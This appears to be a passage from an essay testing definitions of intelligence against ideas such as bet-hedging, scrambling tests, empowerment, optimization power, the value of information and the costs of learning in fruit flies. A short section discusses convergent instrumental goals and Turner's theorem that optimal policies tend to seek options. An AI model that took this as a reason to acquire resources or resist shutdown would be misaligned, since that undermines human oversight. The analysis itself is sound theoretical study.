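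| Strategy | Good year | Bad year | Average | Geometric mean | After 10 good and 10 bad years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 3 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.77 | 0.006 |
| Steady | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| One third risky, two thirds steady | 1.73 | 0.8 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 26 |

The risky strategy has the highest average, but its population shrinks in the long run. A good year and a bad year together multiply the population by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is the same as multiplying it by √0.6, or about 0.77, each year. This figure is the geometric mean, and over a long period the population almost always shrinks at close to this rate.

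The average of 1.6 is still correct. After 20 years, the expected size of the risky population is about 12,000 times its original size. But more than a quarter of that figure comes from the one case in about a million in which all 20 years are good. The risky population has only a 13% chance of being larger than the steady one after 20 years.

The calculation assumes that a bad year hits everyone at once. If the risky population were large and each member's luck were independent of the others' every year, it would grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year. The same strategy can therefore last or die out depending on whether bad luck hits the whole population at once.

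The third row of the table shows bet-hedging, in which a third of each generation takes the risk and the rest play safe. The mixture outgrows both pure strategies because the safe members limit losses in bad years and the risky ones provide most of the gains in good years. Some desert plants do something similar by producing seeds that don't all germinate in the same year. The seeds don't need to sense anything, although they would do better if they could detect which kind of year was coming.

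Bet-hedging supports the proposal's claim that a system can widen its range over time without adapting. But the system that lasts is the lineage, since each seed has only one chance to grow and may well fail. Few people would call the lineage intelligent, even though it copes with good and bad years indefinitely.

### Things that last without intelligence

Chen uses viruses and tardigrades as counterexamples to the view that intelligence is adaptation. Some viruses can infect several species, and tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, survive freezing temperatures and high pressures, yet people usually credit both with little or no intelligence. These examples count even more against defining intelligence as operating in more situations for longer, because viruses and tardigrades do exactly that.

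A defender could reply that a tardigrade is hardly operating when it survives extremes, since it often does so by drying out and almost stopping its metabolism. But that standard would also exclude much of a bear's winter. Chen's third example, small jumping spiders that use different movements to catch different prey, is less convincing because the spiders are choosing actions to suit the situation, which many people would take as a modest sign of intelligence.

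Non-living things make the problem worse because they can persist without being intelligent. A rock can outlast every animal, and Djordjevic mentions crystals, flames and hurricanes, all of which can build or maintain order.

The proposal ranks the rock above the crow, so it doesn't help to say that intelligence comes in degrees and that rocks have a little of it. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar debate about cognition, between those who see a continuum and those who see distinct kinds. The second group warn that permissive definitions could trivialise cognition by extending it to anything that organises itself or responds.

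A better defence is that a system cannot last in a difficult environment without knowing something about it. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of whatever it regulates. They expected this to show what a brain must do to keep its owner alive. However, the result applies to systems that regulate something by acting, so it doesn't apply to rocks. "Model" is also a weak term here, meaning that the regulator's actions correspond to the states of the thing it regulates, which can be true of a good thermostat.

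### The scrambling test

Ashby held that a good regulator blocks the flow of variety from disturbances to the essential variables. His example was a skilled provider whose family live through hard times without noticing. A thick wall can also block disturbances, but Ashby was more interested in what he called active defence, as when a swordsman survives a duel unharmed. We could tell the two kinds of defence apart by blindfolding the defender, which would probably kill the swordsman but matter much less to someone in heavy armour.

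Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, turned this idea into a general test, which is the best repair available to the proposal. An experimenter separates the system from its environment, chooses a timescale, and measures the system's viability at the end of that time. The experimenter then repeats the process after scrambling the information that links the two, so that the system's state no longer matches its surroundings. The result is

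ΔV = viability without scrambling − viability with scrambling

If we swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to crumble within a year. If we move a hurricane to another area of warm ocean under cool air, it will be about as strong after an hour as it would have been otherwise. But if we move birds that store food to random places, they can't find their stores and are more likely to die within the year. ΔV is therefore small for rocks and hurricanes and large for the birds. It is negative for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

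Partial scrambling shows how much of the information matters. In one of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's simulations, food is in one of five places arranged in a row. The agent starts in the middle and knows where the food is. Knowing the exact place takes log₂5, or 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat from one place away, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the middle three. It survives just as well with 1.37 bits, enough to tell "far left", "near" and "far right" apart.

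Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) applied the test to a simulated forager in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*. The forager burns fuel at a constant rate, turns towards any food it detects within a distance R, and collects food within a smaller distance r. The researchers added noise to its sense of direction at 200 different levels and ran the simulation 10,000 times at each. The noise barely changed the forager's expected lifetime up to a certain level, above which the lifetime fell sharply.

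If r is half of R, the forager can be wrong by up to 30 degrees and still pass close enough to collect the food. So the threshold is log₂6, or about 2.6 bits each time it detects food, and greater accuracy has almost no benefit. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024) found a similar pattern in a simulated bacterium that follows chemical signals. Moderate cuts to its sensing barely reduced its survival, but deeper cuts reduced it a lot.

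The forager model also shows why a long life is weak evidence of skill. With a completely random sense of direction, the forager's expected lifetime is

(starting fuel ÷ rate of burning fuel) ÷ (1 − v/v*)

Here v is its speed and v* is the speed at which the food it runs into by chance would replace all the fuel it burns. At half of v*, it lives twice as long as its starting fuel would last. At 90% of v*, it lives ten times as long, and as its speed approaches v*, it can live almost indefinitely without knowing where any of the food is.

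### What the test excludes and lets in

The test doesn't count toughness, so it excludes rocks. It also excludes the bet-hedging plant, because the same share of its seeds germinates whatever the year is like. A supporter who adopts the test therefore has to give up the idea that any wide, lasting range counts. But the test doesn't require learning. A bacterium that follows one fixed rule passes as long as its survival depends on what it senses.

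Systems can still pass the test just by being in the right place. Suppose pines grow on a mountain and palms on a warm coast. If we swap them at random, many will die, so the match between tree and place counts as valuable information, even if a gardener planted every tree. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's second version of the test scrambles only the information a system picks up as it goes along. This version would exclude the gardener's choices, but the bacterium would still pass.

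The test misses some skills too. If we scramble a chess program's information about its opponent's moves, it will play terribly but keep running, so ΔV is zero. The test also misses any ability that serves a goal other than survival, including a goal that requires the system to stop existing. A crow in a park full of food may get a low score because it would survive even with scrambled information, but the same crow would get a high score in a hard winter. The test measures how much a system depends on information in a particular environment, so it can't replace a measure of range.

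Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the result depends on how the experimenter separates the system from its environment, and on the timescale and starting conditions. The bird that stores food would probably score as low as the rock if the test covered an hour instead of a year. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the settings that reveal the most meaningful information, but leave this for future work. *Causal Leverage Density* (2024), which generalises the test, also requires the user to choose the timescale and what to scramble.

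The experimenter also has to choose how to measure viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use low entropy, roughly meaning that the system stays within a small share of its possible states. They concede that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so the measure doesn't guarantee that a system remains the same kind of thing. A more natural measure would be the probability that the system stays within the limits for survival, but nobody can specify those limits precisely, even for the bacterium *E. coli*. Sowinski and colleagues present viability as coming from the system itself, unlike an assigned goal, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert stress that the scientist chooses the measure, though they think one could perhaps be derived objectively.

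### The charge of circularity

If "intelligent" just means "good at surviving", then "it survived because it was intelligent" explains nothing. Critics of evolutionary theory have made the same complaint about "survival of the fittest". Ashby's account of evolution is open to it too, because whatever remains after the forms that could not survive have disappeared is bound to look good at surviving. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* describes living things as the product of two billion years of this process, and the brain as a means to survival.

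Ashby went further and claimed that isolated systems of a very general kind all move towards states that strongly resist change. The online notes *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* call this partly an overstatement, since some chaotic systems never settle. But to the extent that Ashby was right, we should expect to find durable things everywhere, whether or not any of them are intelligent.

Philosophers of biology, including Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, answered the complaint about fitness with the propensity account, which defines fitness as an organism's disposition to survive and reproduce in a given environment, not its actual record. In the same way, sugar is soluble even if nobody puts it in water. If lightning kills one of two identical twins and the other later has children, the twins were still equally fit.

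A supporter of the proposal could likewise define intelligence by a system's chance of lasting instead of how long it has lasted, since a system can last a long time by luck. If 1,024 systems each have an even chance of failing every year, on average one will still be running after ten years, although it was never any better than the others. Ashby's wording is close to this definition, since he wrote that a better regulator gives an organism a larger chance of survival, other things being equal.

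Claims about chances can be wrong, so they aren't empty. Sowinski and colleagues used geometry to calculate how much noise the forager could tolerate, and the simulated lifetimes dropped at about that noise level. If they had dropped at a different level, the researchers would have had to reject the calculation.

This answers the charge for claims about particular traits, but not for the general claim that intelligent systems tend to last. If intelligence is defined as the chance of lasting, that claim is still true by definition. To make it testable, a supporter would have to identify intelligence another way, such as by how well a system predicts its surroundings, and then check whether systems that predict well last longer. The propensity account also doesn't distinguish intelligence from toughness, since a rock has an excellent chance of lasting.

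A supporter also has to choose how to rank strategies from the probabilities of their outcomes. Mills and Beatty measured fitness by the expected number of offspring. By that standard, the risky strategy in the growth example is fitter than the steady one, with an expected value of 1.6 against 1.1, even though its population will almost certainly die out. Ranking by the geometric mean puts the steady strategy first.

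## Whose objective counts

Whether a system operates well in a situation depends on what someone wants from it, even if that is only for it to survive. A robot mower that cuts the grass to three centimetres in every garden in town has a wide operating range if the owners want lawns, but none if they want hay meadows.

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, criticise Legg and Hutter's definition for assuming that a system already has clear goals. They argue that an environment doesn't really give rewards; some of its states are more favourable than others relative to the system's goals. They also reject a "universal goal" that would cover every possible goal, because any actions that serve some of these goals will frustrate others. If half the gardeners want short grass and half want long grass, a mower that always cuts and one that never cuts satisfy the same number of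 people.

They instead propose treating intelligence as the process through which agents and their goals form, since a system has to identify a problem before it can solve it. They admit that this concept can "never be spoken of clearly", so it does badly on Carnap's requirement of exactness.

A measure with a fixed reward can also give a low score to a system that is very good at something else. In chess problems called selfmates, White has to force Black to deliver checkmate. Doing this in whole games, against strong opponents who were trying not to win, would take great skill, but a program that did it would score zero on any measure that rewards winning. Legg and Hutter's formula has this weakness because each of its environments comes with its own reward. An AI system whose goals differ from the ones its designers intended may score badly because it is incapable or because it is capably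 pursuing something else, and the score doesn't show which.

### Optimization power

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, avoids a fixed reward by using the system's own preferences. We rank all possible outcomes from best to worst by those preferences and see how near the top the actual outcome is:

optimization power = log₂(1 ÷ share of possible outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

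A system that gets its second-best outcome out of eight has 2 bits of optimization power, because two of the eight outcomes are at least that good. One that gets its best outcome out of 1,024 has 10 bits. If some outcomes are more likely than others to begin with, we add up their probabilities instead of counting them. The selfmate program now gets a high score, because being checkmated is at the top of its ranking.

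To use the formula, we need to know what the system prefers. If a coin lands in some irregular pattern over 30 flips, someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly that pattern and achieved 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky replies that we should attribute preferences to a system only if this shortens our description of what happens. Here it doesn't, because describing the pattern the mind supposedly wanted takes 30 bits. He also prefers a simpler explanation where one works equally well, so if a coin always lands heads, we can say that without adding that it wants to. By the same reasoning, we shouldn't count a boulder staying where it is as optimization.

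Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and doesn't equate it with this number. "Cross-domain" is similar to the proposal's idea of range, and excludes a program that can only play chess. "Efficient" addresses an early reader's point that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. A millionaire who hires an architect may get a better house than a brilliant but penniless builder.

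Dividing optimization power by the resources used is too crude, though. If a supercomputer achieves 20 bits using 1,000 units of computing and a phone achieves 10 bits using one unit, the phone would count as 500 times more intelligent. It would be fairer to compare the two systems using the same amount of computing, and to repeat the comparison at several amounts.

A harder problem is to say what would have happened without the system. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) calls this the default distribution, and a reader commenting on the paper argues that finding the right one is nearly the whole problem. For example, getting a taco takes little optimization in Berkeley and a lot in a desert, but measuring the difference requires knowing how likely tacos are in each place. The reader also imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco.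 Pressing the first counts as far more optimization, although both are equally easy to press.

The formula also doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best outcome of three gets 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a version that accounts for these differences without depending on oddities such as how bad the worst outcome is, but doesn't find one.

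### Empowerment

Several researchers have tried to do without preferences by measuring a system's options instead. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, point out that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as status does for a chimpanzee and money for a person. They propose a general measure called empowerment:

empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A

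Here A is the system's next n actions and S is what its sensors register afterwards. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the number of bits of information the sensor reading contains about the actions. Empowerment is therefore the most information the system could send through the environment from its actuators to its own sensors.

If each action has a predictable result and the system can observe its state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the system can reach. Suppose a robot on a large grid can stay put or move one square north, south, east or west. In the open it can reach five squares in one step, which gives it 2.3 bits of empowerment. In a corner it can reach three, which gives it 1.6 bits. If someone chains it to the spot, it can reach only the square it is on, which gives it zero bits.

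Empowerment counts only the variety an agent can control. If the floor is so slippery that every action sends the robot to one of the five squares at random, the robot's empowerment is zero, even though it can still end up in five places. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains this by splitting the formula into two parts, one that increases with the variety of future states and one that decreases as those states become harder to predict from the action.

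Klyubin and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated cart with a pole hinged to its top. At each step, the controller could push the cart left or right. Its empowerment was how much ten such pushes could influence the pole angle that the controller sensed. If the pole leaned too far, empowerment was zero, because the pole would fall whatever the controller did. The controller always chose the push that led to higher empowerment, and this kept the pole balanced although nobody had given the controller that goal.

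Knowing which environment it is in never reduces an agent's empowerment and can increase it. Suppose a robot has one button for left and one for right, but the wiring is reversed in half of all rooms. If the robot can't tell which kind of room it is in, its choice of button has no predictable effect and its empowerment is zero. If it can tell, its empowerment is 1 bit. In one experiment, a robot dog tilted its head and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. Information about whether a book was standing there increased the dog's empowerment. An adaptive policy uses the same kind of information.

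However, empowerment measures what a system could do, regardless of what it does. Klyubin and colleagues compare it to removing the controller and studying the "empty shell" that is left. A chess master and a beginner have the same empowerment in the same position. A measure of intelligence based on empowerment would have to score how well a system seeks it, and this can favour strange behaviour. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent could stay in a small area with many reachable states and keep switching between them.

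Researchers also shape the objective when they choose the sensors and time horizon. The controller balanced the pole because the researchers let it sense the pole's angle. If it had sensed only the cart's position, a fallen pole might have mattered much less.

### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, suggest a physical version of the same idea. They measure the diversity of the paths a system might follow from its present state x during the next τ seconds, and imagine a force that pushes the system towards states with more diverse paths:

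S(x, τ) = −k × Σ P(path | x) × ln P(path | x)

F = T × the gradient of S

The sum is really an integral over all possible paths, k is a physical constant, and T sets the strength of the force. Suppose a particle in a corridor of five squares either moves to a neighbouring square or stays where it is at each step, with every available option equally likely. If we set k to 1 and look two steps ahead, the particle has nine equally likely paths from the middle square, so S is ln 9, or 2.20. S is 2.06 from a square next to the middle and 1.59 from an end square, so the force pushes the particle towards the middle.

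In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, a particle in a box moved to the centre, and a cart swung up a hanging pole and balanced it. In two more ambitious tests, a disc used a smaller disc to free a third from a tube that the first was too large to enter, and two discs worked together to pull both ends of a string and bring an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer modelled these two tests on puzzles for animals such as chimpanzees and crows, and suggested that the force might be a general model of adaptive behaviour.

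Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the formula can't explain the two simpler results. If random noise is equally strong everywhere, every starting point has the same path entropy, so there is no force. In the corridor, the force exists only because the particle has fewer random moves at the ends. With three different moves available from every square, S would be 2.20 everywhere. Kappen says the noise in the published examples is equally strong everywhere, and that walls that a particle bounces off without losing energy don't change this. He allows that the objection might not apply to the tool and string puzzles if parts of the system are hidden.

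The formula also fails in continuous time, because the path entropy becomes infinite. Kappen suggests measuring the entropy relative to some reference motion, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify one. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, wrote that their main relations had appeared in his own work a decade earlier and called their claim about maximising the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

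These objections concern the explanation more than the behaviour, since Klyubin and colleagues had already balanced a pole with a clearer method. Researchers still use the idea. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes how populations of agents that maximise path entropy form spatial patterns. But unlike empowerment, path entropy counts variety that the system can't control, which makes it a flawed measure of ability. A rudderless boat in rapids could score higher than a well-steered one on a calm lake.

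The maximum occupancy principle goes further and treats variety as the goal itself. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, explains that an agent following this principle gets a reward at each step of

α × H(action | state) + β × H(next state | state, action)

where H is entropy and α and β are weights. An agent that chooses evenly among four actions gets α × ln 4 from the first term, while a dead one gets nothing from then on. Food is therefore valuable only because it lets the agent continue to act in varied ways. Kiefer argues that such agents appear to pursue goals because the model already contains a survival instinct, hidden in the way it divides the world into actions and states. If he is right, this approach assumes an objective too.

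### Why open options help on average

A measure called POWER, from the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues, keeps objectives in the formula but averages over many of them:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the largest total reward an agent can expect from s onwards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. The average is over a distribution of reward functions. We subtract R(s) because the agent gets it whatever it does next, and the fraction in front turns the total into a reward per step.

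Suppose one agent is in a lobby that leads to a single room, and another is in a hall that leads to three. An agent that enters a room must stay there forever. Each room gives its own fixed reward r at every step, so its discounted total from the next step onwards is r × γ ÷ (1 − γ), and multiplying this by the fraction in the formula gives r again. POWER is then the average value of r in the best available room.

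If the rooms have independent values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, we can calculate this average. The best of n rooms is worth less than x only if all n are, which has a probability of xⁿ. Its average value is

∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n ÷ (n + 1)

This gives 0.5 for the lobby and 0.75 for the hall. Each extra room adds less than the one before, and nine rooms give 0.9. The advantage also depends on several assumptions, as the table shows.

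| Assumption | Lobby (one room) | Hall (three rooms) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knows the values and picks the best | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| The agent picks a room blindly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The three rooms always have the same value as each other | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| As in the first row, but reaching the hall costs 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Even in the first row, the hall isn't better for every objective. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best, so the agent would do better in the lobby for one objective in four. A stronger result holds when an agent gains options without losing any, because the best option in the larger set can't be worse than the best in the smaller one. This requires that the agent chooses well, that adding options has no downside in itself, and that there are no other players who might react to them.

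Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, the optimal policies for most reward functions lead towards states with more options. The theorem applies to optimal policies, so it doesn't show that any particular real system will behave this way.

This partly answers Weinbaum and Veitas's point about a universal goal. They are right that any fixed series of actions serves some goals at the expense of others. But the agent in the hall chooses a room after it knows its goal, so its position can be better on average across goals even if no fixed series of actions is.

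### Scoring the goals that most agents share

Some things, such as energy, information and continued existence, are useful for almost any final goal. Writers on AI call these convergent instrumental goals. Defining intelligence as the tendency to achieve them would avoid the problem of the fixed reward. A machine that made paperclips and one that made staples would both need energy and raw materials, so we could compare them without deciding which product was better. "Tendency" means success across many environments, so an agent wouldn't lose credit for bad luck.

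This definition works poorly for tasks that end after one move. If someone asks a system a hard mathematical question and switches it off after the answer, the system gains nothing by collecting resources for later moves, yet answering may still have taken a lot of intelligence. A defender can reply that the tasks that matter most, such as inventing a technology or running a company, take many moves, but this reply restricts the definition to tasks of that kind.

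The definition also mixes ability with patience and ambition. An impatient agent will collect fewer resources than a patient one even if it plans equally well. A gifted mathematician who wants only to prove one theorem and turns down every promotion will also collect fewer. Agents with modest abilities may not share many instrumental goals, because they sense and control different parts of the world. A bat and a mole would need quite different lists of goals, and someone would have to decide how to compare them.

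We could instead measure how many different goals a system could reach if it had them. A machine that only ever makes paperclips would do badly as a whole, but its planning component might do well if connected to other goals. This measure separates ability from motivation better, provided the system has a planning component that we can test separately. In an animal's brain, ability and motivation may be impossible to separate.

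### Goals that use up the options

Sockeye salmon swim upriver, spawn once and die soon afterwards. Until it spawns, staying alive helps a salmon reproduce, just as it would help an animal pursue almost any other goal. But spawning means giving up all its remaining options. A salmon that always maximised its empowerment would avoid spawning and leave no descendants.

The same is true of devices that people build for a single use. A fuse protects the wiring in a house by melting when the current is too high, and a fuse that survived every surge would be defective. The fuse's purpose is like an objective that, in the example of the rooms, gives a reward of 1 to the room off the lobby and 0 to the other three. The hall is worth nothing for this objective, so its average of 0.75 over all objectives is irrelevant.

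Pursuing a goal that destroys the system can also require considerable skill. In 2017, NASA's controllers steered the Cassini probe into Saturn so that it could not later crash into and contaminate one of the planet's moons. The manoeuvre left the probe with no options, but it achieved the objective of protecting the moons.

Being able to operate in a wide range of situations usually helps a system achieve its goals, but it doesn't define intelligence. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* likewise says that an AI system can increase its ability to maximise utility by increasing its future options. If we don't know a system's objective, the range of outcomes it can bring about is useful evidence of its ability, because that range would help with most objectives it might have. If we do know the objective, it is better to measure how well the system achieves it across the environments it may face.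 The orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, is a separate claim.

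## When adapting beats the best non-adaptive policy

Once we know a system's objective, we can calculate how much it gains by adapting. The fair comparison is with the best non-adaptive policy available. In the stone house, the learning thermostat did much better than a device set to six o'clock, but slightly worse than one set to four.

### The value of information

Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and a farmer has to choose a crop before the year begins.

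| Crop | Wet year | Dry year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-year crop | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Dry-year crop | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Compromise crop | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Without a forecast, the farmer should plant the compromise crop and get 6. With a perfect forecast, the farmer can plant the right specialised crop and get 10 every year. The difference of 4 is the value of the information:

value of information = E[max over actions of u] − max over actions of E[u]

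Here u is the payoff and E is the average over environments. In the first term the farmer chooses after learning what the year will be like, and in the second term before. The value can't be negative if the information is free, because the farmer can always ignore it.

Real forecasts are sometimes wrong and often cost something. If a forecast is right with probability q and costs c, a farmer who follows it gets 10q − c on average, so adapting beats the compromise crop only if 10q − c is more than 6. At a cost of 1, q has to be above 0.7. The farmer would get 7 with an accuracy of 0.8 but only 5.5 with an accuracy of 0.65. The less accurate forecast would be worth following if it were free, because the farmer would then get 6.5.

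The value also depends on how good the compromise is. If the compromise crop yielded 9, even a perfect forecast would be worth only 1. The extreme case is the thermostat set to four o'clock, where adjusting the setting to suit the house would gain nothing as long as fuel doesn't matter.

A fairly accurate forecast can be useless if one environment is much more common than the other. Suppose 90% of years are wet, so that the wet-year crop yields 9 on average. If a forecast that is 80% accurate predicts a dry year, there is still a 69% chance that it will be wet. The wet-year crop is still the best choice, so the forecast never changes what the farmer plants. Eliassen (2009) makes the same point about foraging animals, for which acquiring information is valuable only if it changes their behaviour in a way that increases their fitness.

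*The fitness value of information* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010) gives an example in which an organism can develop in one of two ways, with no compromise between them. The first gives it a fitness of 5 in a wet year and 1 in a dry year, and the second gives it 1 and 3. A cue that always predicts the year correctly is most valuable when one year in three is wet, because the two fixed choices are then equally good. It raises average fitness by 4/3 over either fixed choice in that case, and its value falls as either kind of year becomes more certain.

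### Learning from past years

A system that learns from experience uses the past to forecast the future. If each year has a probability s of being like the one before, a farmer who prepares for a repeat of last year forecasts with accuracy s. With s = 0.9 and a cost of 1, this farmer gets 8 on average, which is more than with the compromise crop. If each year's weather is independent of the last, s is 0.5 and the farmer gets only 4.

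Learning is also unnecessary if the environment hardly ever changes. If it has been wet for a thousand years, selection or a designer can supply a system already specialised for wet years, which gets 10 without losing anything to learning. Learning is most useful in between, when conditions last long enough for experience to be a good guide but not long enough for selection to produce a specialised system. *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) reports a consensus among theorists that the predictability and timescale of environmental change are crucial to when learning evolves.

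Whether adapting is worthwhile also depends on how long the system operates. Suppose the farmer moves to a region where the years are either all wet or all dry, but doesn't know which. The farmer can plant the compromise crop in the first year, watch the weather, and then switch to the right specialised crop, which earns an extra 4 in each later year. If switching requires new equipment that costs 20, the farmer has to stay at least seven years to come out ahead.

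The longer a system has to operate in a stable but unfamiliar environment, the more it gains from learning about that environment. This is awkward for the proposal that intelligence means operating in more situations for longer, because it gives supporters who value duration a reason to value adaptation as well, at least as a means.

### How much a signal can add to growth

The farmer's payoffs add up from year to year, but a population's growth factors multiply. As in the bet-hedging example, what counts in the long run is then the average logarithm of the growth factor. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues proved that there is a limit to how much a signal can increase it:

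long-run growth with the signal − long-run growth without it ≤ I(E; C)

The mutual information between the state of the environment, E, and the signal, C, is I(E; C) = H(E) − H(E|C). Here H(E) = −Σ p(e) log₂ p(e) is the uncertainty about the environment before the signal, and H(E|C) is the average uncertainty after it. With two equally likely kinds of year, the uncertainty is 1 bit before the signal. A signal that is 80% accurate reduces this to 0.72 bits, so it carries 0.28 bits of information.

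Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues explain the limit with an extreme case. Suppose there are ten equally likely environments, and an organism survives only if it has developed in the right way for the one it meets. Without a signal, a lineage does best by spreading its members evenly over the ten forms, and a tenth of them survive. A signal carrying 1 bit narrows the possibilities to five, so a fifth survive. The signal doubles the number of survivors, so the base-2 logarithm of that number rises by exactly 1.

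In the general proof, the growth rate equals a fixed amount minus two penalties. One is the uncertainty about the environment. The other is a mismatch, which measures how far the lineage's spread of forms is from the spread that would suit the odds. A signal reduces the uncertainty by exactly I(E; C), so growth could increase by more than this only if the signal also reduced the mismatch. It can't, because a lineage that can match the odds well after every signal can also match the overall odds at least as well without one, by producing the same forms in the same overall proportions.

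We can check this by treating the farmer's numbers as the growth factors of a plant population in which every plant gets the same signal.

| Accuracy of the signal | Mutual information (bits) | Gain without a compromise form | Gain with a compromise form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

If there is no compromise form, the best policy without a signal is to make half the plants wet-year specialists and half dry-year specialists, which multiplies the population by 5 every year. A perfect signal increases this to 10, a gain of 1 bit. If there is a compromise form, the population already grows by a factor of 6 without a signal, so a perfect signal adds less.

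Even with a signal, a population should often hedge. A farmer who gets a forecast with an accuracy of 0.8 does best by relying on it completely, but a plant population that did this would die out the first time the signal was wrong. If a compromise form is available, the population should make only half of its plants specialists for the predicted kind of year. It then grows by a factor of 8 when the signal is right and 3 when it is wrong.

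In the simplest cases, the value of a signal doesn't depend on the payoffs. Bergstrom and Lachmann show in *The fitness value of information* that if organisms with the wrong form for their environment always die, the payoffs for the right forms cancel out, and the signal's value equals the mutual information between the signal and the environment. But the information has to be about something that matters to the organism. In a later paper with the same title, Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues point out that the time of sunrise on Mars contains as much information as the time of sunrise on Earth, but few if any species on Earth have a use for it.

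The limit also assumes that all members of the population receive the same signal. Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, show that a population can exceed the limit if each member senses the environment with its own random errors. In the example without a compromise form, suppose each plant has its own sensor that is right 80% of the time. In a large population, about 80% of the plants will be right every year, so the population grows by a factor of 8 instead of 5. This is a gain of 0.68 bits, although each sensor provides only 0.28 bits. Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019), in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells*, found more generally that signals of this kind are always worth more, on average, than their mutual information.

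Rivoire and Leibler connect this to Ashby's law of requisite variety. In one version of the law, the value of information for control can't exceed the mutual information between a disturbance and a measurement of it. A population whose members make independent errors can exceed this limit, because the population as a whole has more accurate information than any single member.

How much a slightly better sensor helps depends on what the system would do without it. In the model in *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025), the first bit of information adds the most to growth, and each additional bit adds less than the one before. This result assumes that the population always divides itself between two forms in the same proportions. In the farmer's case, a forecast with an accuracy below 0.6 is worth nothing, because planting the compromise crop is better than acting on the forecast.

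### What learning costs animals

The same reasoning predicts when animals should evolve to learn. Suppose an insect can lay its eggs in two places, and one of them is better in a fraction f of generations, where f is more than half. An insect born preferring that place chooses correctly with probability f, while one that learns from its own experience does so with probability r. If learning takes no extra time or energy, it does better only when r is greater than f. With r at 0.8, learning does better if f is 0.6 but worse if f is 0.9.

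Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested this kind of prediction by letting fruit flies evolve under different patterns of change. Such experiments aim to find out how change and reliability affect the evolution of learning and fixed preferences, according to Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, a page from Dunlap's laboratory. In work described in *Origins of Knowledge*, the researchers paired an unpleasant taste with either a colour or an odour for dozens of generations. The results supported the hypothesis that what a species can learn depends on how reliable the associations it met during its evolution were.

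These experiments are stronger evidence than comparisons between species, because the researchers controlled how the environment changed. Dunlap and colleagues note that such comparisons depend on assumptions about the species' evolutionary past that are often impossible to check. But a fly choosing between two options in a laboratory has a much simpler problem than most animals in the wild.

Learning also has drawbacks. *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence* lists several, including the energy that nerve tissue uses, the time it takes to gather information, the risk that the information is unreliable, and exposure to predators. It also describes a clear benefit in grasshoppers, where better learners grew faster.

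Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, kept populations of flies for 51 generations in conditions designed to favour learning. The flies had to remember which of two foods had contained a bitter chemical and avoid laying their eggs on it after the chemical was gone. *The quick are the dead* summarises findings that flies bred for better learning had shorter lives and competed less well as larvae.

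Flies bear such costs whether or not they ever use the ability. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, tested whether using it has a separate cost. They compared flies that repeatedly had to learn with flies of the same genotype that didn't, so any difference would come from the learning itself, and reported that there was such a cost. An animal may therefore bear both costs, like the farmer who pays for forecasting equipment and then for each forecast.

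Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for long life had almost 40% less learning ability when young, although the difference disappeared with age. They concluded that the trade-off between learning and lifespan works in both directions. Among these flies, a definition of intelligence that rewards only lasting longer would therefore favour the poorer learners.

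Not all species show costs this large. *What are the costs of learning?* compared parasitic wasps bred for fast learning with ordinary ones and found no difference in lifespan, fat, body size or number of offspring. The only sign of a cost was that the fast learners gradually lost their advantage once selection for it stopped. But the wasps lived in comfortable conditions, and a cost may show up only when food is short.

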